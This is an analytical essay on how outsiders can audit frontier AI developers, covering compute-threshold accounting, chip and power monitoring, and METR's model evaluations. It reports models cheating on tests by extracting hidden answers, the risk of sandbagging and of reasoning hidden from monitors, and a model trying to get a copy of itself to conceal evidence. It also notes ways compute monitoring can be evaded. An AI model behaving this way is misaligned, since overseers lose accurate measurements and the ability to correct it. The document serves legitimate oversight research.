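Crypto exchanges showed in 2022 how easily readers can mistake a narrow report for a broad one. After the exchange FTX collapsed that November, several rivals published "proof of reserves" reports to reassure customers that their coins were still there. The largest exchange, Binance, hired the accounting firm Mazars to compare the bitcoin it held with the bitcoin it owed customers at a single moment on 22 November. Mazars reported that the holdings came to 97% of customer balances, or 101% after counting bitcoin that Binance had lent to customers against other collateral.

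Mazars performed agreed-upon procedures for Binance and gave no opinion. Its report covered only bitcoin, not the rest of Binance's finances, so it could not show that the company was solvent. In December, Mazars suspended this kind of work for crypto clients, citing concerns about how the public understood the reports.

The PCAOB warned investors in March 2023 that proof-of-reserves engagements are not audits and that the reports give no meaningful assurance. Such a report may leave out what a crypto exchange owes and whether it borrowed assets to make its reserves look sufficient. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 100 coins but has only 70. It borrows 31 for a day, and an accountant correctly reports that it holds 101. Customers who read the report believe their money is safe, but the exchange is 30 coins short again once it returns the loan the next morning.

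A compute certificate can mislead in the same way if a hurried reader thinks an accurate figure for one run covers everything the company trained. Stating plainly what the auditor did not examine would prevent some misreadings, but Mazars's experience suggests that a disclaimer inside the report may not be enough.

### When the company refuses access

A developer may have good reasons, such as security or a customer contract, to withhold some records from an auditor. Under the accountants' rules, those reasons don't make up for the missing evidence.

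The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* requires an auditor to ask management to lift any limit it imposes on the audit that is likely to affect the opinion. If management refuses, the auditor normally raises the matter with the board and looks for another way to get the evidence. If there isn't one, and undetected errors could have a material effect confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which is favourable except for that part. If the effect could be both material and pervasive, the auditor withdraws from the audit or, if that isn't possible, disclaims an opinion. Under the American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 3105*, an auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion when the client imposes restrictions that significantly limit the audit.

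AS 3105 also requires the exception in a qualified opinion to describe the possible effect on the figures, rather than the restriction itself. An auditor who couldn't see the logs for Cluster B could write "except for any computation that the Cluster B logs might have added to the total", but not "except that we did not examine Cluster B". The first wording makes clear that the total could be too low.

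Deleted records can raise the same problem. Under AS 3105, a qualified opinion or a disclaimer may be appropriate if evidence once existed but is no longer available because of management's record retention policy. A developer that deletes its job logs after 90 days could fail to get a clean opinion on a run that ended six months earlier, even if nobody meant to hide anything.

A narrow assignment is different from one where the client restricts access. An accountant may report on a balance sheet alone, provided the client doesn't limit access to the records behind it. By the same logic, an auditor could give a clean opinion on one training run without examining the rest of the company, as long as the opinion covered only that run and the auditor could see everything about it.

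Brundage and colleagues want frontier AI auditors to draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. They cite ISA 705 and AS 3105 as precedents, but neither standard goes that far. Under ISA 705, an auditor needs sufficient evidence of a misstatement to give an adverse opinion, which declares that the accounts are wrong. If a company refuses access, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, issues a disclaimer or withdraws. Readers who learn of the refusal can still treat it as evidence against the company.

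### Four levels of assurance for AI companies

The accountants' rules depend on a company keeping orderly books and auditors knowing how to read them. Neither is assured for training runs and model tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor sees and how much they have to assume. They attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates, and the dates in the table are theirs from January 2026.

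| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can still miss | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, some internal documents, written representations | Abilities that need skilled prompting to bring out, gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed runs, any deliberate concealment | Available already |
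| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, compute allocation records, staff from several departments | Problems outside the samples, undisclosed runs, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, detailed logs and compute accounts, any process or decision the auditor wants to examine | Tampered monitoring, collusion among several parties, compromised hardware supply chains | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
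| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the infrastructure, physical sites at short notice | Wholly new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in established cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors take the company's representations largely at face value, but they test the model themselves. They can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests and responses, run their own private tests and try to provoke harmful behaviour. In a sample conclusion from Brundage and colleagues, the auditor reports finding no sign, in three weeks of testing through an interface, that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This resembles an accountant's limited assurance, but it usefully includes how long the auditor tested and by what means.

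AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests to see whether staff ran them as described, and they look for sandbagging, where a model performs worse on a test than it could. They also compare statistical signatures of the model's behaviour to confirm that the version they examined is the one customers use. These checks can expose a company that is careless or publishes only its most favourable results. Auditors must still assume that the samples are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

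An AAL-2 auditor therefore cannot rule out an undisclosed training run. The auditor may be able to check a figure for a known run against the allocation records and sampled logs, but Brundage and colleagues expect claims about compute use to rest largely on trust at the lower levels, because compute is technically hard to account for. AAL-3 is the first level at which they suggest the kind of conclusion a compute cap would need: "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". Even there, the auditor assumes that the monitoring works as intended, and a reader who expects the company to exploit every weakness would not rely on the result when the stakes were very high.

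AAL-4 is for that reader. Brundage and colleagues intend it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China, and they borrow its methods from arms control. Several independent teams would work without shared dependencies, inspect sites without warning, and take apart sample chips to look for tampering. Whistleblowers could earn a bounty for reporting unaccounted-for compute. Brundage and colleagues consider this level infeasible today and AAL-3 very difficult at best.

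The early examples they name are modest. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, and they count this review among the first AAL-1 audits. They also mention an outside review of OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model with publicly released weights. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried out software that would let an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing secrets to each other, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

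Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The date they set for AAL-2 has passed, but it depended on investment in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. Neither the White House accord nor the Illinois law specifies a level of assurance. The access the Illinois law grants could support an AAL-2 audit if the auditor asks for enough and the developer doesn't dispute what access is necessary.

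### Is the lowest level an audit?

Brundage and colleagues concede that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. They include it because it provides meaningful evidence compared with a company's self-assessment and auditors can do it now. If the scale began at AAL-3, there would be no level that companies could be asked to meet this year.

This defence is reasonable for tests of a model's abilities. An outside team that chooses its own tests and runs them without the company's filters gets its evidence directly, and AS 1105 ranks direct evidence above second-hand evidence. If the model readily produced working attack code, the team would probably notice. A favourable result should therefore make a reader more confident, though less so for abilities that only an expert could draw out.

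The defence is much weaker for claims about the company. Suppose an AAL-1 report includes the developer's statement that it did no other large training run. The auditor has only passed the statement on, so including it in the report adds nothing to the developer's word. Accountants can conduct limited-assurance work mainly through inquiry, so the "limited" label isn't absurd, but a reader could easily assume the auditor checked everything in the report to the same standard.

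The word "audit" makes that mistake more likely. Brundage and colleagues warn of an expectations gap in finance, where the public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud but auditors promise much less. They also define frontier AI auditing as work based on deep access to non-public information and write that it "does not yet exist", which is hard to reconcile with calling METR's review an AAL-1 audit. "Limited independent assessment" would be a safer name. If the word "audit" stays, the report should mark which statements the auditor tested and which it only received from the company.

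### The developers' view

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, argues in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. It says internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring independent methods, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. Brundage and colleagues agree that audits complement internal work.

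The Forum describes three uses for an outside assessor. An assessor may confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, reviewing their design or examining the argument that leads from the results to a safety claim. An assessor may instead use its own methods to probe the model, or supply expertise or extra staff that the developer lacks, for instance in a classified field. These uses provide different kinds of evidence. The Forum acknowledges that repeating a test can expose a scoring error that a review of the test's design would miss. An assessor who fills a gap in the developer's staff may greatly improve the safety work without checking any of the developer's claims.

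The Forum also gives practical reasons for restraint. Few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely, repeating every test takes a lot of time and computation, and a model may answer the same question differently on a second try. The Forum's report excludes wider AI auditing and legal compliance checks, so its guidance doesn't cover a claim that a company carried out no undisclosed training runs.

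The larger disagreement is over who decides how closely an outsider looks. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their methods and widen the scope when they find something troubling. The Forum describes developers engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold. A targeted check saves effort if the model really is far from the threshold, but that judgement usually comes from the developer's own tests. A developer that has underestimated its model may therefore order a check too shallow to reveal the mistake.

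## Can an outsider tell whether a compute threshold was crossed?

Outsiders can judge how far a model is from a compute threshold more easily than how far it is from a safety threshold, because they can estimate training compute from a few quantities that developers sometimes publish. A rough estimate is enough when the total is far from the threshold. When the total is close, even two people with full access to the records may disagree about whether the threshold was crossed.

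### Two ways to count

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in training, it does about two operations per parameter, or weight, to make a prediction, which engineers call the forward pass. It does about four more in the backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters. This gives the first formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

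Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token. For these, only the active parameters count.

The second formula starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, gives the usual range for language models as 20% to 60%.

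Suppose a developer trained a model with one trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The developer used 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 60 days at 40% utilisation, so the second formula gives about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP. The run exceeds a limit of 10^26 FLOP only under the second formula.

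Both counts can be correct. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results from the forward pass and computes them again during the backward pass. The chips do this work twice, but the first formula includes it only once. Recomputing two-fifths of the forward pass would add 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Chips also fail during long runs, so the developer has to restart from the last saved copy and repeat the steps taken since. Repeating a little under 2% of the work would explain the rest of the gap. Restarts usually add less work than recomputation does. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that failures every three hours reduced the utilisation of Meta's Llama 3 run by only about 1%.

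An auditor who counts parameters and tokens could therefore honestly certify that the run stayed below 10^26, while one who reads the chip counters could honestly certify that it went over. Someone else might use the hardware formula and still get 9 × 10^25, because engineers also use "utilisation" in a narrower sense that excludes repeated work, and by that measure the run's utilisation was 34.7%. The hardware total crosses 10^26 at 38.6%, so readers of a certificate based on chip records need to know which kind of utilisation the certifier used.

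### What belongs in the total

The American state laws don't specify whether recomputation counts. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) settle this and several other questions. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that developers should count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities.

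| Item | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | Count computation that directly updates the model; leave out the training of separate models that score its answers |
| Synthetic data, which a model generates for use in training | Count the work of generating it, including discarded samples, unless the data are publicly accessible |
| Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a "parent" model | Leave out the computation that trained the parent |
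| Abandoned runs and experiments | Leave them out if only people learned from them; count training whose weights the new model reuses |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave it out |
| Number format | Count every operation equally, whatever its precision |

Under these rules, the invented run comes to about 9 × 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines don't mention steps repeated after a crash, but here those steps would add less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

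Synthetic data could change the answer. Suppose another model with a trillion active parameters generated 10 trillion tokens for the developer, who kept the best one trillion among the 15 trillion used in training. Generating a token takes a forward pass, or two operations per parameter, so generating all 10 trillion used 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's method includes all of that compute and gives a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A certifier who counted only the compute for the tokens the developer kept would report 9.2 × 10^25.

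Assuming the wrong number format can cause a larger mistake. Chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a certifier who uses the 16-bit peak speed for a run that used 8-bit numbers will report about half the true total. When a developer mixes formats on the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format, since this may overstate the total but shouldn't understate it.

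Whether a model crosses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP can depend on the rule about distillation, as it does for V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and that it trained the model on more than 32 trillion tokens before further stages of training. The first formula gives about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP for the 32 trillion, 6% below the threshold, and another 2.1 trillion tokens would put the model over it. DeepSeek then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train specialist versions separately, and combined them into one model by distillation. The guidelines leave out the computation that trained the specialists if they count as parents, but if they count as earlier stages of the same model, their training could put V4-Pro over the threshold. An outsider can't settle this from the published figures, and even the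 developer's own logs wouldn't be enough without a ruling on what a parent is.

The Commission also lets a developer use any method if, in the developer's best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. The developer should document its assumptions and uncertainties. If the limit is 10^26, an estimate between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.43 × 10^26 means the true figure could be above or below the limit. Both counts of the invented run fall in this range.

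Even an estimate within 30% of the true figure can be hard to achieve without good records. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model's documentation gave the number of chip-hours but not the utilisation, so the Commission assumed 50% and estimated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Assuming 30% utilisation would have given 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 40% lower.

A regulator can ask for both calculations and compare them. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two. They would treat a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That test would catch a crude lie, but a developer could still pass after understating its compute by half, or after falsifying the inputs to both formulas consistently, because a regulator who only compares the two totals relies on the developer for all the inputs.

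### Estimates without records

Leading developers now publish fewer of the inputs to the formulas. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the compute of such models anyway. According to its *Estimation* page, it applies the two formulas where it can and fills gaps with assumptions, such as a utilisation of 30% to 50%. When it knows too little for either formula, it can work backwards from a model's test scores. Researchers use models whose compute is known to fit a curve relating compute to scores on each test, then read off the compute that matches the unknown model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the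 estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for the older DeepSeek-v2, when the true figure was 1.0 × 10^24.

Test scores have since become a poorer guide to training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that newer methods of training models to reason let developers match earlier performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but very likely used less compute. Epoch AI doesn't use test scores to estimate the compute of reasoning models.

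Epoch AI gives each estimate one of three confidence ratings, each with a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time. An estimate is useful for checking a certificate when its whole range falls on one side of the limit. The table applies this test to a certificate for compute below 10^26 FLOP.

| Epoch AI's rating | 90% range | Estimate supports the certificate if it is below | Estimate contradicts the certificate if it is above |
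|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 either way | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | A factor of 10 either way | 10^25 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 either way | 3.2 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

If the errors are symmetrical on a logarithmic scale and the reader has no other information, an estimate exactly at one of these cut-offs means there is about a 5% chance that the true figure is on the other side of the limit. For an estimate of 9 × 10^25 with the best rating, the chance that the run exceeded the limit is 44%.

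Some real estimates are far enough from a threshold to show which side a model is on. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in 2025, used 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and calls the estimate "high-precision". If that means accurate to within a factor of three, the low end of the range is about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a certificate that Grok-3 used less than 10^26 would be hard to believe.

A reader would learn very little from others. Epoch AI's "low-precision" estimate for GPT-4.5 is 6.4 × 10^25, and a tenfold error in either direction would put the true figure anywhere from well below the American threshold to well above it. Its speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, and it thinks the true figure is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. In mid-2025 it counted 33 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, and another 22 that it believed were below the threshold but couldn't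 rule out.

Epoch AI rates a compute estimate as confident when the developer has reported the relevant details directly, because the calculation then leaves little room for error. But if the developer understated the number of training tokens, Epoch AI's figure will be too low as well. Such an estimate can catch a mistake in the developer's arithmetic, but it still relies on the developer for its inputs. An estimate from test scores or a satellite image of a data centre is rougher, but it may be better evidence about a certificate because the developer has less influence over it.

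### One log or every chip

An auditor may need only one authentic log to show that a particular run exceeded the limit, along with the chip type and number format, which together determine the chips' peak speed. For example, if 50,000 chips with a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second work on a single model for 120 days at 40% utilisation, they perform about 2 × 10^26 FLOP. None of the counting rules discussed above is likely to bring that total under 10^26.

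Showing that a training run stayed under the threshold takes more evidence than showing that it crossed, because the auditor has to know that the log covers every stage of training. Erben and colleagues say this requires utilisation logs for the whole run and hardware specifications, and, for the formula based on parameters and tokens, the number of active parameters and tokens at each stage. They advise regulators to accept averages across the cluster, since a run on 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour and chip-by-chip logs would be unwieldy. An auditor could still ask for the individual logs behind an average that looked odd.

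To certify that no run exceeded the limit, the auditor has to account for all the chips the developer could have used. Suppose the developer had 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 9 million chip-days. At the speed and utilisation in the invented run, one chip-day produces about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 2.9 million chip-days. If the auditor can match 8.5 million chip-days to known work, the remaining half million could have produced at most about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That is too little for a secret run above the limit, so the auditor can rule one out without accounting for every hour of chip use.

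But if the developer used the missing time to train the known model further, that would be enough to take it from 9 × 10^25 to 1.07 × 10^26. The unexplained compute therefore has to be smaller than the gap between the largest known run and the limit. The auditor also has to check that the rest of the compute is labelled correctly. If the logs attribute 4 million chip-days to answering customers' questions, a mislabelled training run could easily fit within them.

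The account must also include rented chips. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Their cloud providers already collect much of the necessary data for billing, and an auditor could ask each provider for it directly. But Erben and colleagues warn that a determined developer could split its work among several providers, and an auditor won't request records from a provider it doesn't know about. The auditor would have many places to look, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

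Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could require cloud companies to identify any customer with access to more than a set amount of compute. Banks do something similar to prevent money laundering. The EU would need other countries to cooperate, since about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

Estimates of a developer's total capacity can't replace this accounting. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s (90% range 1.25 million to 2.19 million). The H100 is a widely used Nvidia chip with a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOP per second. At 40% utilisation, 1.7 million of them would perform 10^26 FLOP in about 40 hours. Knowing a large developer's capacity therefore does almost nothing to rule out a run over the limit, and it doesn't show that one took place. At OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai,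 Epoch AI found that final training runs made up only a small share of spending on research compute.

### Power meters, inventories and inspectors

Researchers have looked for physical ways to verify an AI agreement between countries without depending on a developer's records. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the problem into keeping known sites within the rules, tracking new chips into known sites, and finding chips hidden elsewhere. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as limits get lower, because smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings.

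Inspectors are most useful at known sites. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that physical inspection can confirm the number and type of chips in a data centre. This gives two of the four quantities in the hardware formula, the number of chips and, if the number format is known, their peak speed. It doesn't show how heavily the chips were used or for which model. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would add continuous on-site monitoring, including measurements of power, heat and network traffic.

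An outsider can use electricity records to check a developer's account of chip time. Epoch AI estimates a run's power draw by adding allowances for servers and cooling to the rated power of the chips. If the chips in the invented run were H100s, this method gives about 69 megawatts, or 99 gigawatt-hours over 60 days. If the developer claimed to have used the chips for only 30 days, the records would show about twice the electricity expected. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators use energy data this way, as a third estimate alongside the other two.

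It is much harder to tell from electricity use what the chips were doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-positive rate for detecting training this way. Classifiers that also use signals such as network traffic and memory activity have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But if 1 in 100 monitored sites were secretly training a model, and the classifier were right 95% of the time about both kinds of site, about five in six of its alarms would be false. Regulators could use an alarm as a reason to inspect a site, but not as proof that a developer broke a limit.

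A newer approach is to look for a rhythm in a site's power draw. Training repeats the same cycle of work, so the draw can rise and fall regularly, perhaps about once a second, while answering users' requests doesn't produce this pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models how a verifier might use this difference to catch a site that has secretly switched from serving a model to training one. It also identifies the weakness that filtering out the frequencies around the rhythm removes the training signal and leaves the rest of the power record intact.

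Even perfect monitoring of one site would not show that all of an operator's compute had been counted. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a digital fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a cluster, so that its operator can later show that declared work accounts for the traffic. The proposal explicitly leaves aside whether the operator has undeclared chips elsewhere.

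Chip inventories address that question, and they are easier to compile because few companies make the key parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think many of the others are traceable too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total.

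Satellites can find larger data centres by their cooling equipment. This works reliably above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an image classifier that found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it.

Whether that is good enough depends on the limit. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would take about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 1,000 would take nearly eight years. A satellite search could therefore support a claim that nobody had secretly exceeded 10^26 in the past six months, as long as nobody was disguising a large site. It would help little with a limit of 10^25, which 10,000 chips could reach in 29 days.

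Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be difficult to conceal. A site at the top of that range could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. Scher and Thiergart add that developers may increasingly be able to combine small clusters for a single large run. If they can, inspectors can't safely ignore small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that whistleblowers could help find hidden sites, but smaller sites have fewer workers who might report them.

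## What does an outside safety evaluator take on trust?

An evaluator who wants to check a safety threshold has to test the model itself, because no formula converts the number of chips and days used in training into a measure of danger. The developer decides which version the evaluator gets, for how long, and what to explain about its training.

In November 2025, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. METR asked whether the model, or OpenAI's likely improvements on it over the next six months, could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, or could acquire and defend the resources to run independently of people. It concluded that both were unlikely.

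The main evidence was a test of the model on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. Using estimates of how long each task takes a skilled person, METR fitted a curve to find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% range from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then projected OpenAI's progress on pessimistic assumptions and got a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought a model would need a horizon of more than 20 hours to pose either danger.

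### Five assurances from OpenAI

To draw its conclusion from the test, METR had to assume several things it could not see. It sent OpenAI a list of questions and published a summary of the answers, noting that it had not independently verified them and assumed they were true. Accountants would call these answers representations. Several concern the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working towards an answer.

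| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told it | What could be wrong if the answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Training gave the model no incentive to hide information or mislead the test | Nobody artificially suppressed relevant capabilities, and no training directly pushed the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces | The score may be too low, and an innocent-looking trace means little |
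| The model is not much better than earlier ones at underperforming on purpose or tampering | Its capabilities fit the trend from added training compute, and OpenAI had no particular reason to think its traces were harder to monitor | The model may have fooled METR's checks |
| METR's results match what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted the core results, and had shared any method known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI's staff may be able to get much more out of the model than METR could |
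| The model has no unexpectedly easy way to sabotage safety work at OpenAI | OpenAI did not rely on it for critical safety or evaluation work, and kept some human oversight of security-critical functions | The model could do harm inside the company despite a modest score |
| The 20-hour upper bound is reasonable | Confidential information | The forecast may be too low, and readers can't tell why |

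Some of METR's findings would stand even if all five answers were false. The model and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each of two long programming projects. METR's software flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff who read those runs confirmed 14. The model seemed to do worse in OpenAI's own Codex software than with METR's tools. These findings describe the version METR received, used in the ways METR tried.

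The conclusion that the model was low-risk depends on more than these facts. If OpenAI had a technique that doubled the model's performance and did not mention it, METR's measurement would still be an accurate record of the test, but it would understate what the model could do. The forecast would be unreliable too, because it starts from the measured horizon. METR had some protection against such an omission. The result matched the trend from earlier models and the other benchmark scores METR had seen, and once a model is on sale, thousands of customers may find out if it is far better than an evaluator thought. Customers are much less likely to discover a false statement about how OpenAI trained the model's reasoning.

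A statement about training can also determine how much one of METR's own tests is worth. Evaluators worry about sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) and evaluation awareness (a model recognising a test, which may change its behaviour). METR expected that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily tell when it was doing a METR task. To look for sandbagging, METR checked 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, reading 30 by hand and running monitoring software on the other 51. The software flagged seven, but all of them were false alarms.

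In earlier trials, the same kind of monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If the model had sandbagged in one of the monitored transcripts and reasoned about it openly, the monitor would have missed it 21% of the time, so finding nothing favours "no sandbagging" by about 4.8 to 1. But if training had taught the model to keep quiet about such plans, the monitor would have had nothing to find, and the ratio would be 1. For a reader who thinks there is an even chance that training had this effect, the ratio is about 1.7. Although METR ran the monitor itself, most of the result's value depends on OpenAI's answer about training.

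METR had started asking for such answers a few months earlier, when it evaluated GPT-5. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) calls the list a new "assurance checklist" and says OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. That is reasonable if the answers could have been unfavorable. An honest company that had trained its model to hide its reasoning would presumably have admitted it, and METR would have become less confident, but a dishonest company that had done the same would have given the same answers as an honest company that hadn't.

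METR also had little time to recheck its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It received an early version of the model on 4 November and answers to the most critical questions on the 10th. On the 12th it learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing and that it should ideally rerun the tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report on the 14th. The assessment was close to the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels in time and depth.

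OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve publication. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In the same month, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as helping to validate the company's safety claims. An assessment can help validate only the claims it tests, which don't include the five assurances that came from OpenAI.

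### When the test itself breaks down

Even an evaluator with generous access to a model may fail to measure what the model can do. In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the final version, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning traces, a guide to its software and updated answers to METR's questions. METR still could not produce a time horizon it trusted, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software.

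In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what was in a secret set of tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's estimate of the time horizon depended on how it scored runs like these:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
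| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The same choice had mattered much less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon rose from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes when METR counted cheating as success. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. METR has few tasks that would take a person many hours, so a handful of results on them can shift the fitted curve a lot. Discarding the cheating runs left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

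None of the three methods shows whether the model could have done the work honestly. A model that steals the answer may have been unable to solve the task, or may have found stealing quicker. Counting the run as a failure assumes the model was unable to solve the task, which could make a capable model look weak, while counting it as a success assumes the model was able to. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

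Tests that give a model a computer and hours to use it are more exposed to cheating than older tests, because the model has many more ways to get a good score without doing the task. Many earlier evaluations prompted a model as though it were a chatbot answering a user, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

METR still judged whether GPT-5.6 Sol met the "Critical" threshold that OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets for AI that improves itself, and did not believe that it did. Because its own measurement was unreliable, METR relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. Outsiders can examine the trend, but the scores came from the company whose claim was in question. A reader who had already counted them in OpenAI's favour should not count them again because METR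 found them persuasive. METR's review of the scores still adds some evidence, since its experience might have helped it notice an implausible one.

METR saw overt misbehaviour in its own tests, and OpenAI told it about incidents inside the company, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR drew a more debatable conclusion from this. It took the incidents as a good sign, reasoning that a company that detects and reports ordinary misconduct would probably also detect a systematic attempt to gain power. The argument has some force, because a company that monitored poorly or hid bad news would have reported less. But a monitor that catches clumsy deception may miss careful deception, and METR knew only about the internal incidents that OpenAI had noticed and shared.

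If a later model misbehaves much less in tests, the developer may have fixed the problem, or the model may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks an evaluator cannot tell which by testing the model shortly before release, and would need deep access to the company's internal systems to find out.

### An answer that changed when METR asked again

In the summer of 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's own argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little "sabotage risk", rather than testing a model from scratch. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in detail and includes the questions on its checklist, but not Anthropic's answers.

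One question was whether training had put pressure on the model's reasoning traces. If Anthropic had penalised traces that discussed deception, for example, the model might have learned to leave such thoughts out. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

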